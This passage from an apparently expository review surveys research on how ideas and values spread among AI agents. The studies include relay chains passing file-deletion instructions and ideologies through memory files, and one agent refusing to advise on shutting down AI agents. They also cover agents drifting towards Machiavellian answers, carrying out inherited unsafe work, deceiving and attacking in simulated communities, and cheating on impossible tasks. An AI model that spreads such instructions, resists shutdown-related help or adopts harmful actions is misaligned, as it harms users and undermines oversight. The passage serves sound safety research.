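That study also suggests that the effect of extra links depends on whether anyone is arguing the other side. With one persuader, only 22% to 52% of agents in the densest network moved towards the persuader's view, far fewer than in the sparser networks. With two opposing persuaders, the densest network had the larger share moving towards the first (49% to 68%, compared with 37% to 55%). But only one of the five networks was dense, and the researchers set agents' initial stances according to their positions in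 the network, so density may not be the cause.

### Ideas that change as agents pass them on

In a team, the first agent can keep repeating its message. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a relay chain to test whether an idea can spread without that repetition. Two agents, each with a memory file and an editable file of standing instructions, exchange messages for a limited number of turns and then lose their context. An agent that has adopted the idea then meets a new one, for up to ten hops.

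At every hop, the researchers ran the same number of meetings, divided them among the agents that had just adopted the idea, and recorded how many of the new agents adopted it. If a share p of meetings leads to adoption, the idea can spread exponentially when each adopter meets more than 1/p new agents.

This design measures the success rate at each hop, so a chain of ten hops doesn't mean that a typical idea gets that far. If half of all meetings succeeded and each agent met only one other, an idea would survive ten hops in about 0.1% of cases. The experiment produces longer chains by running many meetings at every hop and continuing from the successful ones.

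For the ideological messages, an agent counted as a carrier if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, whether or not this matched the original idea. The researchers tested for the original idea separately, using questions designed to bring it out. For example, they asked agents in the AI welfare chain for advice on shutting down a fleet of outdated AI agents. One declined to help because it had read in its files that such minds had inherent worth. A language model scored each answer from 0 (no sign of the idea) to 2 (a clear sign).

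In some chains, scores for the original idea fell from hop to hop while the share of successful meetings did not. The agents were still spreading something, but it was no longer the first agent's idea. The table gives three examples.

| What agents advocated at an early hop | What agents passed on at a late hop |
|---|---|
| AI systems have rights and moral standing, and each agent should record its own stance on them | A tradition of treating the next agent as a real mind |
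| AI agents owe their existence to American technology | AI agents depend on a certain type of processor and operating system |
| AI is better than humans at deciding how to reach a goal | Keep a set of rules in place until humans set a goal |

This is mutation, and it had two main causes. First, most agents already had default standing instructions, which they were often reluctant to overwrite, so the new idea blended with the old text. In the third example, the late message came from an agent that described itself as "resourceful and direct", words taken from the default instructions. Second, agents retold the idea in their own words, and the new version was often easier for other agents to accept. Ideas lasted better when agents copied the text word for word.

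The changes were therefore not random. If a model tends to turn a harmful idea into a milder one, that tendency acts each time the idea is passed on, like the copying term of the Price equation. It can weaken the original value even while the number of carriers grows. A simulation that stores only a 1 or a 0 for each agent would record a successful spread in all three examples. It needs at least one more number per agent to track how much of the original value remains.

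### Where the idea is stored

Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran chains in which the idea was an action, ranging from creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting files from a user's home directory. Success rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant for the rest of each chain. Some agents wrote the message into their standing instructions and others into an ordinary file, and the chains show how much this difference matters.

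| Where the agent stored the message | Share of carriers | Next agent adopted it | Carrier did not pass it on | Next agent did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Storing the message in an ordinary file mainly reduced the chance that the agent would mention it again. After a reset, the agent often missed or dismissed the file and never raised the subject. On average, an agent with the message in its standing instructions would need to meet about 1.8 new agents to convert one, compared with about 5.9 if the message were in another file. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions might therefore slow this kind of spread considerably, though Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't test that directly.

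### Which agents resist

Susceptibility in the relay chain varied greatly between models, and the more capable ones were not always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the message was in its standing instructions, the first agent refused to pass it on, removed it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were nearly empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although it had been immune to AI supremacy in the coding teams.

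A single susceptibility score per model is too simple. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents never spread an openly harmful ideology in the chains, but they did spread the instruction to delete files. The researchers had also tuned most of the messages to Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so other models may have resisted partly because the messages did not suit them.

How readily agents adopted ideas also depended on their existing instructions and situation. Agents with nothing to do and no defined identity adopted ideas most readily. Giving agents a coding task reduced the spread, mainly because those carrying the message focused on their project files and did not pass it on. A strong personality did little to prevent adoption. For example, one agent instructed to talk like a pirate accepted the message in pirate dialect. Agents were much more suspicious when their instructions described the conversation as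 part of a social network.

The strongest protection came from a short paragraph in the standing instructions that warned of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves". It made agents almost completely immune, and the researchers failed to develop messages that could get past it. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded the carrier to delete the message from its own instructions. An epidemic model would therefore need to include recovery through contact with warned agents, as well as their resistance to infection.

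It is less clear how well a warning would work against values that spread without an explicit request to pass them on. The messages in these experiments told agents to recruit others, which is easy to recognise. When an agent only sets an example, such as by putting speed before caution, other agents have no such instruction to reject. A warning might also make agents too suspicious of legitimate requests, and earlier work has found that some defences against instructions that spread between agents impair collaboration.

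Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the current risk is real but limited. When they moved the chain to a local copy of a social network for AI agents, they couldn't produce ideas that spread through posts alone. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, unrelated posts competed for their attention, and reposts diluted the message further. The original chain made it easier for ideas to spread because agents started with little context, met a partner automatically and could talk for ten or more turns. But agents had little time to act in each session, and an idea might spread further in a system that runs for months.

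### Drift in competitive games

An agent's answers to questions about its values can change even when nobody asks it to adopt an idea. Chang, Luss and colleagues tested this in more than 3,500 games with four models (*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, 2026). Three copies of a model played five rounds of one of three types of game. In each round, each copy sent one short message and then chose whether to cooperate with each opponent.

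The games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken (in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players) and the stag hunt (in which a player does best by cooperating, but only if the other player also cooperates). Before and after each game, the researchers tested the players on 12 traits, including agreeableness and Machiavellianism, with sets of yes-or-no questions.

The study follows a player whose default system prompt described it only as a competitive game player that should read the instructions carefully. In some games, the other two players had the same prompt. In others, one was prompted to value cooperation and honesty, and the other to win by any means, including lying. The table shows how the default player's Machiavellianism score changed, in percentage points. The last two columns cover games in which the player received extra text before every turn.

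| Model | All players default | Mixed players | Mixed players, system prompt repeated | Mixed players, prompt and trait statements repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

The first column covers games without a malicious player, so any change there comes from the game itself or from playing against similar agents. One version of the prisoner's dilemma also included an announcement that the lowest scorer would be shut down, which may have affected the answers.

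The difference between the first two columns is a better measure of contagion. Averaged over the test's four antisocial traits, scores rose 25 points more in mixed games for Llama and 9 points more for DeepSeek. For Qwen and gpt-oss-120b, the difference was only one or two points. The study is therefore good evidence that some models pick up antisocial answers from others, but not that language models do so in general.

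Repeating the system prompt often made the drift worse, and for Qwen it turned a fall in Machiavellianism into a rise. Repetition had seemed a promising remedy because models tend to give less weight to the initial instructions as a conversation grows longer, which may contribute to drift.

Chang and colleagues explain this by noting that much of a model's character comes from its training and is not in the system prompt. The default prompt contained nothing about kindness or honesty, so repeating it reminded the player to compete but did not restore the cooperative habits that the game was eroding. When the researchers added statements that the model had strongly endorsed before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness and respect, most of the drift disappeared or reversed.

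The explanation is plausible, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The added statements came from the same sets of questions as the tests, so the players had just read strong hints about how to answer. Better behavior in a new task would be more convincing evidence. The researchers also didn't measure the effect of repeating a prompt that already describes good values. Repetition probably strengthens whatever a prompt says, rather than being harmful in itself.

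Unlike the changes in subliminal learning, these took place in the context, so they would probably disappear after a reset unless the agent had written something down. The study did not test whether a player that had become more Machiavellian would pass the trait on in its next game.

### Origination, adoption and recovery

An agent that almost never starts misbehaving by itself may still continue misbehaviour already under way. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to explain how a population could go wrong even though its members pass ordinary safety tests. They separate three processes. In origination, an agent begins an unsafe plan without having seen another agent do so. In adoption, an agent receives an unsafe plan and continues it. In recovery, an agent stops, or someone isolates or resets it.

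The model applies these processes to sessions, because two copies of one language model can be in different states at the same time. It adds one state to the standard epidemic model, for a session that has received unsafe material but not yet acted on it. A session that recovers does not gain lasting immunity.

Keeping origination separate is useful because it grows with the size of the system. If each decision has an independent probability p of starting something unsafe, the chance of at least one case in M decisions is

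1 − (1 − p)^M

If the probability p that a decision originates the behaviour is one in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 0.2% in a test of 20 decisions and 63% over 10,000 decisions. Lowering p delays the first case but doesn't change how far the behaviour spreads afterwards.

To measure adoption, Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios covering work such as releasing software, handling refunds and protecting medical records. Each gave the agent two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that would cause harm and a fourth that would resolve the problem safely. A Qwen model with weakened safety training began an unsafe attempt, which stopped just before the harmful action took effect. The researchers then gave the model under test this record as if it were its own earlier work, with the instruction "Continue".

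The researchers compared this with a normal task and with a direct request for the same harmful action. They counted harm only if the agent carried out the prohibited action.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

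Testing only normal tasks would make all four models look fairly safe. Testing only direct requests would show that Qwen was a problem, but it would make GLM-5.3 look much more resistant than it was when it inherited work. Qwen already complied with nearly every direct request, so the inherited record made little difference.

The last step of the unsafe work seemed to matter most. DeepSeek caused harm in 85% of trials when the researchers gave it the complete record, but in none when they gave it only the first 25%, 50% or 75%. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in six of 60 trials with partial records, and in all six the record included a complete tool command. This suggests that a ready-made action influences an agent more than a long account of the reasoning behind it. However, these comparisons were exploratory, and the shorter records differed in more than one way.

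DeepSeek's partial trials also show that the absence of harm isn't the same as recovery. The model didn't choose the safe solution in any of its 60 trials. It ran out of time in 22 and left the other 38 unresolved. A simulation that counted these trials as recoveries would overestimate how quickly a population returns to normal.

The figures are too uncertain to use directly as rates in a simulation. The researchers ran each scenario only once in each condition. Even if the trials were alike and independent, finding no harm in 20 trials would be compatible with a true harm rate of up to 13.9%. The inherited record also appeared to the agent as its own earlier work, which may carry more authority than a message from a colleague. Adoption through ordinary messages could therefore be much less common.

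The experiment also did not show a cascade. It tested a single handover of unsafe work that the researchers had deliberately produced, and none of the agents passed the behaviour on to another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that to estimate the risk of an outbreak, they would need to measure origination, contact, onward spread and recovery in one system. Their results support one necessary part of the explanation, that agents that do little harm on normal tasks can still adopt unsafe behaviour at a high rate.

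### What a given mix of values causes

Researchers can also decide in advance which agents hold which values and observe what the community does. This can show why the spread of a value would matter, though not how it spreads. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in CIVA, a simulated community where 25 GPT-4o agents had to gather enough resources each day to stay in the simulation. Every day, each agent chose one of three factories to work in, and the workers at a factory shared its output equally. Agents could also exchange messages, give resources away or attack one another.

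Zhang and colleagues used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of ten basic values in some or all of the agents. When they weakened benevolence in every agent, the population quickly collapsed. Strengthening power as a value kept the population low. Weakening tradition produced a brief boom before the population settled.

To describe how close a community was to collapse, they estimated how the population tended to change at each size. A large population tended to return to a stable level after small losses, but below a certain size it tended to keep shrinking. The gap between the stable level and that threshold is the number of agents a stable community can lose before it is likely to fail. It was 19.0 agents with values unchanged, 5.4 with benevolence weakened, and 11.2 with power weakened. Strengthening power had also harmed the population, so the effect of strengthening a value cannot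 be inferred by reversing the effect of weakening it.

The population measure often responded unevenly to the share of agents holding a value. It changed abruptly when about 25% of agents had weakened benevolence, and when about 75% had strengthened power. The same increase of ten percentage points might therefore have little effect in one community and a large effect in another.

Behaviour recorded in the interaction logs may explain this. In communities with weakened benevolence, some agents sent friendly messages to weaker neighbours before attacking them. Strengthened power was associated with more betrayal and deception, but also with somewhat more cooperation, perhaps because agents seeking power form alliances. GPT-5 identified these behaviours, and it may share blind spots with the GPT-4o agents it was judging.

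Zhang and colleagues designed CIVA as a stress test. Resources are scarce and no institution punishes attacks, so benevolence probably matters more there than it would in a well-supplied company with access controls. The agents also got their values from instructions, and an agent told to care less about others may behave differently from one that came to care less through experience. The exact tipping points varied between models and shouldn't be applied to other systems.

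In *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave groups of 4, 10 or 30 Llama agents personas based on the same theory of basic values. For 25 rounds, the agents could invite one another to talk, and then each proposed two rules for the community. Each agent's conversation memory held only five items, and a short survey checked its values every five rounds.

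Agents with assigned values mostly sought out others like themselves. Those with a single value formed tight clusters with few links between them, while those with two related values formed more connections across clusters. Agents without assigned values had looser and more random contacts. In simulations of spread, the contact network can therefore depend on the values spreading through it. A value that leads agents to prefer like-minded partners might become well established in one cluster and rarely reach the others.

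The mix of values also affected the rules that agents proposed. The researchers sorted the rules by their resemblance to the ideas of three political philosophers. In groups without assigned values, nearly 90% of the top-rated rules emphasised consensus and the common good, in the tradition of Rousseau. In groups with assigned values, the figure was 80.3%, and another 15.7% emphasised individual rights and fair procedures, in the tradition of Locke. The difference is modest and would be about six rules in a group of 30 agents proposing 60 rules.

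Huang and colleagues also report that larger and more diverse groups had deeper discussions and developed better rules. The gains were smaller between 10 and 30 agents than between 4 and 10. They describe the work as exploratory and give few statistics. They conclude that diversity makes values more stable, but present no survey scores showing how much, so the study is weak evidence about whether values last.

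A modeller could combine this work with studies of spread by forecasting what share of agents will come to hold a value, then simulating a community with that mix. This would be reasonable if the value spread quickly and the community responded slowly. Otherwise, the two processes would affect each other. In a mixed CIVA community, for example, agents that run out of resources disappear, so if benevolent agents give too much away, selection may reduce their share even while their messages persuade others to be generous.

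## How a simulation tests a theoretical claim

A run with live language models shows what one group of agents did under one set of instructions. Researchers usually want to draw a more general conclusion, such as that copying the fastest AI agents will make a population careless. A simulation can test a claim like that if the modeller specifies in advance which mechanism the claim relies on and what result would count against it.

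### One claim, worked through

Suppose the claim is that a preference for speed over caution takes over a population of AI agents because the operator copies agents that have it more often. The smallest model of this copying advantage needs a number of agents, a state of 1 or 0 for each, and a copying rule. The rule can be the one from the earlier example of drift, where the operator copies agents one at a time and favours those with the preference. The agents need no memory, tasks or messages, and adding any of these would make it harder to tell what caused the result.

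The control is the same model without the mechanism, so the operator copies all agents equally often. The modeller then varies what the claim leaves open, such as the population size and the size of the advantage. In a model this simple, a formula gives the chance that every agent ends up with the value. The table shows that chance when 40% of agents hold the value at the start.

| How much more often the operator copies a holder | 10 agents | 100 agents |
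|---|---|---|
| No more often (control) | 40% | 40% |
| 5% more often | 46% | 86% |
| 50% more often | 82% | almost 100% |

The value takes over in 40% of the control runs by luck alone. A modeller who ran only ten agents with a 5% advantage would see a takeover in nearly half the runs and might attribute it to selection, although selection added only six percentage points. The claim holds when the advantage or the population is large, and barely holds when both are small.

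The table also assumes perfect copying. If one copy in a thousand loses the value and no agent ever regains it, a finite population will always lose the value eventually, though a large one may take an extremely long time. A small change to an assumption that looks harmless can therefore change the final outcome.

### What the runs can support

Four claims about this population sound similar but need different evidence.

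| Claim | What a simulation can contribute |
|---|---|
| The value can take over | One run in which it does |
| Selection is enough to make it take over | Runs with and without selection, across a range of other assumptions |
| It can take over only through selection | A counterexample, which refutes the claim; no number of runs can prove it |
| It will take over among one company's agents | Little, without measured rates and a comparison with real agents |

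One run is enough to show that something can happen, because a run is a kind of proof. Epstein (2005) points out in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science* that the result of every run follows logically from its starting state and rules. This is true even of runs that use random numbers, since a computer calculates those from a starting value by a fixed procedure. But the proof shows only what follows from the assumptions, so someone who doubts them has no reason to accept the conclusion.

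To show that a mechanism is sufficient, a modeller has to rule out other causes of the result within the model and state the conditions under which the mechanism is sufficient. In the example, a 50% advantage is practically sufficient among 100 agents but fails in nearly a fifth of runs with ten agents.

It is easier to refute a claim that something is necessary than to establish it. The control runs refute the claim that the value can take over only through selection, because takeovers continued after the modeller removed selection. If they had stopped, the runs would have shown that selection was necessary in this model, but the value might still take over through persuasion in a different model.

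To predict what will happen, a modeller must also calibrate the model by setting its parameters from measurements, and validate it by checking it against observations not used to build it.

### Growing a pattern and explaining it

Many modellers hope to explain an existing pattern. In *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, Epstein (1999) argued that explaining how a social pattern formed requires showing how individuals following plausible local rules could have produced it.

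Epstein criticized the habit, common in economics, of explaining a pattern by showing that it is an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. That may explain why a pattern lasts, but it doesn't show that a population would ever reach it, or reach it in a reasonable time. In the naming game, for example, agreement on either word was sometimes stable, but large populations starting from scratch always settled on the same one.

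A simulation can also be informative when it fails to reproduce a pattern. Epstein describes a project that simulated the Anasazi, who farmed a valley in Arizona from about 800 and left it around 1300. The modellers reconstructed the valley's water, soil and droughts year by year, placed simulated households where the real ones had been in 800, and gave them rules for choosing homes and farmland. The simulated population rose and fell at about the right times and crashed around 1300, but it did not disappear. One interpretation is that the valley could still have supported some people, so hardship alone doesn't explain why everyone left.

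Epstein did not claim that growing a pattern in a simulation is enough to explain it. One well-known program draws a very realistic fern, but it draws the tip first, then some outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how ferns grow. In the 2005 paper he adds that simulated Anasazi might reach the right settlements by stumbling around backward and blindfolded, but that nobody would accept this as an explanation.

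Several plausible models may produce the same pattern. Suppose every agent in a company's fleet puts speed before caution. A simulation in which agents persuade one another could reproduce this, and so could one in which the operator copies the fastest agents. The true cause might be a line that the operator added to every system prompt at once, with no spread between agents. We can't distinguish these explanations from the final pattern, but we might from the order in which the agents changed. If agents persuaded one another, the change should have followed the links between them, while a new system prompt should have changed them all together.

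Epstein says modellers must then test the competing rules directly, for instance in psychology experiments. This is easier with AI agents than with people, because researchers can measure a language model's transmission rule directly. *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) describes a way to find rival explanations. Modellers normally design agents by hand, but this method starts with the target pattern and uses a computer to evolve agents that generate it. If the search finds several very different kinds of agent that fit equally well, the pattern alone is weak evidence for any of them.

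Epstein's requirement is reasonable for patterns that arise through interaction, but he wrote in 2005 that it was challenging to devise any rules that would generate a given pattern. Language models probably make this much easier, because they were trained on text about people and can produce familiar social behaviour without a modeller specifying how. Generating a pattern with such agents is therefore a weaker achievement than generating it from three stated rules.

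### Axelrod's model and random change

Robert Axelrod's 1997 model of culture addresses a puzzle, which is why groups stay different if people become more alike whenever they interact. Each agent on a grid has F features, such as language or diet, and each feature takes one of q possible traits. Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, in *Global culture*, set out the steps that the program repeats:

1. Pick two neighbouring agents at random.
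2. Count the features on which they have the same trait.
3. Let them interact with a probability equal to that count divided by F.
4. If they interact, one agent copies the other's trait on a feature where they differ.

In Axelrod's model, every interaction makes two neighbours more alike, but the grid can still settle into several uniform regions that share no traits with the regions next to them. Neighbours with no traits in common never interact, so the borders between these regions are permanent. Axelrod took this to illustrate how convergence between neighbours can leave a whole society divided.

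He also suggested studying what would happen if traits sometimes changed spontaneously. Klemm and colleagues did this by adding a fifth step, in which one agent changes one feature to a random trait with a small probability r. Suppose the agents on either side of a border have traits (1, 4, 2) and (3, 5, 6), so they share no traits and cannot interact. If the second agent happens to change to (3, 4, 6), the two share one trait in three and can interact with probability 1/3. One region may then absorb the other. A uniform population is more robust, because a single odd trait either dies out or spreads to everyone, and both outcomes make the population uniform again.

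In the simulations, occasional random changes eventually led to a single culture. Frequent changes kept the population diverse, because new differences appeared faster than copying removed them. Klemm and colleagues calculated that the switch between these outcomes occurs when the rate of random change, r, is roughly 1/(N ln N), where N is the number of agents. This is about 1 in 460 for 100 agents and 1 in 92,000 for 10,000 agents. A rate of 1 in 5,000 should therefore produce one culture in the smaller population and lasting diversity in the larger one. Unlike the frozen regions in Axelrod's model, the regions in this diverse population keep changing.

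Without random change, the number of possible traits determines whether one culture dominates. On a grid of 2,500 agents with ten features, one culture dominated when each feature had fewer than about 50 traits, and the population stayed fragmented when there were more. With any random change, the number of traits had almost no effect unless there were very few. A model without random change is therefore a poor guide even to a population in which random changes are extremely rare.

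Klemm and colleagues then removed Axelrod's own mechanism, the tendency to interact with similar agents, which had seemed to preserve diversity. Agents now copied their neighbours however little they had in common. As long as there was some random change, the size of the largest culture depended on r and N in the same way as before, so removing the mechanism made no visible difference.

The type of random change also matters. When Klemm and colleagues disturbed a settled population by replacing all of one agent's traits at once, the population stayed diverse if the number of possible traits was large enough. For AI agents, this might correspond to an operator replacing an agent, while a change to a single trait might correspond to an agent rewriting one of its notes. To predict whether a mixed population would stay diverse, a modeller would have to measure how often each happens.

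Flache and Macy (2011), in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, restored Axelrod's conclusion by changing how agents influence each other. In the original model, an agent responds to one neighbour at a time. Flache and Macy let several neighbours influence an agent together, while keeping the agent's preference for similar neighbours. Diversity then became much more robust to random changes, because an agent that picks up an odd trait is influenced by several neighbours that agree on a different one. Flache and Macy conclude that diversity may last because groups discourage experiments and innovation.

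### When less communication helps

A sound result can turn into poor advice, as happened with another model. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that a community of scientists can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. The more reliable communities were also slower to reach a conclusion.

In the usual illustration, doctors choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though they don't know this. Each doctor uses the treatment she believes is better and shares the results with her contacts. Bad luck in the early trials can persuade every doctor to drop the new treatment. Nobody then tests it, so no new results can correct the mistake.

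A simplified calculation shows how limited communication can help. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 51%. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on 100 patients, and a doctor drops it if fewer than half of the patients she knows about recover.

If every doctor sees all 1,000 results, there is a 25% chance that fewer than half of the patients recover and all ten doctors drop the treatment at once. If the doctors instead form a ring, and each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours, each has a 34% chance of dropping the treatment, because 300 patients are a less reliable guide than 1,000. But all ten will drop it at once only if fewer than half of the patients recover in every set of three neighbouring doctors, which is less likely than fewer than half recovering overall. Any doctor who continues will produce new results that may lead her neighbours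 to resume the treatment.

The benefit depends on the two treatments being hard to tell apart. If the new one cured 60% of patients, the combined results would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of misleading everyone, so sharing everything would be faster and carry almost no risk.

*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) varied the parameters of Zollman's model and found that the benefit of less communication was not robust. According to a summary quoted in *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), the benefit appears only for problems where the better option is hard to identify. A misleading result is also less likely to sway a larger group, because accurate results from other members are more likely to outweigh it.

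Rosenstock and colleagues argue that only robust results should guide real communities, and that reducing communication is "a robustly poor recommendation". Zollman's simulation still refutes the claim that more communication always makes a group more reliable. But it can't show whether restricting messages between AI agents would help them reach the truth unless the operator already knows how hard their problem is, in which case the operator might not need the agents' answer.

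### Does evolution favour AI over humans?

In *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024) ask whether evolution favours AI over humans. They simulated a platform similar to YouTube with 10 AI agents and 20 simulated humans. None of them ran on a language model, and both groups followed the same program except for the advantages that the researchers gave the AI agents.

Each agent has a belief, a number from 0 to 9 that represents a position on a contentious issue. At every step it can broadcast a message, which is a number on the same scale, and it sees four messages from others. It is more likely to see messages from agents that are influential or close to it on a map of social groups. It may then adopt the belief in one of those messages, with a probability that depends on how much weight it gives the sender and how close the new belief is to its own.

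Every 50 steps, an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the small neural networks that choose the messages, favouring networks whose messages attracted more views. Agents also lose a little fitness for sending messages that differ from their own beliefs. Beliefs carry over unchanged through all 1,000 generations of a run.

Bossens and colleagues tested four possible advantages for AI, separately and together. AI agents could send messages twice as often as humans, evolve five times as often, start with more influence over what others see, or have their belief permanently fixed at 0. The fixed belief represents propaganda, and they measured its success by the share of humans who ended up with belief 0.

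| Advantage given to AI agents | AI's share of views | Humans with belief 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 5% |
| Faster evolution | 36% | 5% |
| More frequent messages | 49% | 5% |
| More influence | 68% | 4% |
| Belief fixed at 0 | 34% | 48% |
| All four | 84% | 49% |

With all four advantages, AI agents' share of views ranged from 60% to 95%, depending on how much weight the platform gave to influence when it recommended content. The paper's headline range is 80% to 95%. AI agents made up a third of the population, so they would get a third of the views by chance.

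Running each advantage separately is good practice, and it shows that faster evolution had very little to do with the result. It raised AI's share of views by two or three percentage points, which is less than the variation between runs, and made no difference in a version with 300 agents. None of the conditions turned evolution off for everyone, so the study can't show how much evolution contributed overall.

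Much of the gain in views follows directly from the assumptions. Ten AI agents posting at every step produce as many messages as 20 humans posting at every second step, and AI received 49% of the views (60% in the version with 300 agents). The influence setting makes people more likely to see AI content, so it raises views almost by definition. These runs are most useful for showing the relative size of the effects once someone has measured the real advantages. Bossens and colleagues note that real AI systems might post far more than twice as fast as people, so their assumptions could also understate the effect.

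Nearly all of the propaganda result comes from a different assumption, that the AI agents' belief is fixed at 0 while humans remain open to persuasion. The AI agents have no other advantage in that condition, so ten humans with the same fixed belief would have had the same success. As in the averaging model, an agent whose belief never changes can draw the others' beliefs towards its own.

The finding that AI propaganda can "typically convince 50% of humans" also needs qualifying, because the figure is an average over four rules for how agents change the weight they give to different senders. With all four AI advantages, 72% of humans adopted belief 0 when the weights never changed, 68% when changes in the weights had momentum, 35% when agents gave more weight to successful senders, and 22% when the weights changed at random. None of these results is near 50%, so the average mainly reflects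 which rules the researchers chose to include.

Cutting agents off from half of their possible sources raised the highest figures to about 85%. Penalising messages that contradicted the sender's own belief lowered success from 38% to 30%, but only under the rule that gave successful senders more weight.

Group size had the largest effect. With 100 AI agents and 200 humans, AI still received about 80% of the views, but only 12% of humans adopted belief 0, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Bossens and colleagues suggest that the humans in this version believed a much wider variety of sources. The result comes from only three runs per condition, but it suggests that the 50% figure is specific to small groups. It also shows that AI agents can receive most of the views without having much influence on what humans believe.

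Bossens and colleagues present the system as a way to explore plausible mechanisms and say that it can't provide conclusive evidence. They still advise platforms to limit how often a channel can post and to recommend a variety of sources. A limit on posting would reduce AI's share of views in this model, but the separate runs don't suggest it would reduce propaganda, because posting more often had no effect on beliefs by itself.

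### Feedback between a model and its users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which language models learn from what people write, people take up ideas from the models' answers, and later models learn from those people. Lock-in is a state in which one set of beliefs stays dominant while the alternatives fade. The hypothesis is that the loop "will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs" that are hard to change. This is a prediction about the real world, so it needs more support than a claim that lock-in is possible. Qiu and colleagues examine it using a mathematical model, a simulation with language models and records of real conversations.

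The mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement at every step. The AI combines its own evidence with everyone's current estimate. People don't talk to one another, so each person combines her own evidence with only the AI's estimate.

The problem is double counting. A person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier estimate. To see the effect, let q be an agent's confidence (the inverse of the variance of its estimate), and let p be the confidence justified by its own measurements. If the AI gives people's confidence a weight of λ₁ and people give the AI's a weight of λ₂, then

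q_AI(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + (N − 1)λ₁ q_person(t)

q_person(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + λ₂ q_AI(t)

Over two steps, the loop multiplies existing confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate. New measurements soon have almost no effect on the estimates, so errors in the early ones become permanent.

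With 100 people, a weight of 0.1 in each direction gives exactly 1, so even slight trust can be enough. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of this quantity. Estimates moved towards the truth at 0.9 and 1.0, but with too much confidence at 1.0. At 1.1, every run settled on a wrong value.

Weakening the feedback while keeping everything else the same is a proper control, and it shows that self-reinforcing double counting is sufficient for lock-in within the model. But in the theorem, "wrong" means only that the final estimate is not exactly right, so an error in the third decimal place would count. The agents also never discover that the AI is repeating their own views back to them, though real people might. Qiu and colleagues note that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on people could weaken the loop.

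In the second part of the study, 100 agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions on four contentious topics taken from a Reddit forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played a knowledgeable authority, which saw the agents' beliefs and gave them a belief in return. The agents then updated their own beliefs according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. GPT-4.1 placed every belief on a scale between two extremes. Over 200 rounds, initially divided views became concentrated near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic.

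This shows that a population of language-model agents can converge when an authority feeds the population's own views back to it. It is weaker evidence that the feedback caused the convergence. Agents that trust the same authority would probably converge even if its opinion were fixed in advance, and the main results don't include that comparison. The prompt may also have encouraged extreme views, because it required agents to take an unambiguous stance and not call the issue complex. Since the agents received no new evidence during a run, the simulation couldn't test whether their final beliefs were hard to change.

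Finally, Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations between about 167,000 users and OpenAI's models over one year. They measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Over time, this diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users.

The more specific prediction was that diversity would turn downwards whenever a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. This happened at all three replacements the researchers could study, though some other measures of diversity gave less consistent results. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two effects were statistically significant.

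These findings fit the hypothesis, but a new version can also differ in its abilities, style and the requests it refuses, any of which might change what people write to it. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others.

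## Records of how ideas spread among real AI agents

To test a simulation, a modeller needs observations of AI agents whose interactions the modeller did not script. Four records provide such observations: a year on the social network Chirper.ai, two weeks on a similar site, Moltbook, an hour and a half of a Google DeepMind experiment, and several days in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked another company. In each, many agents ended up behaving alike, but it is much harder to tell whether they picked up the behaviour from one another.

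### Why shared causes look like contagion

Suppose 100 copies of one model have the same impossible task and read the same message board. Each copy that hasn't cheated has a 5% chance of cheating in any hour, whatever the others do, and posts its cheat on the board when it does. The first cheat appears after about 12 minutes on average, and half the copies have cheated after about 14 hours. By the end, 99 of the 100 have cheated after seeing another copy do so, even though the posts didn't influence any of them.

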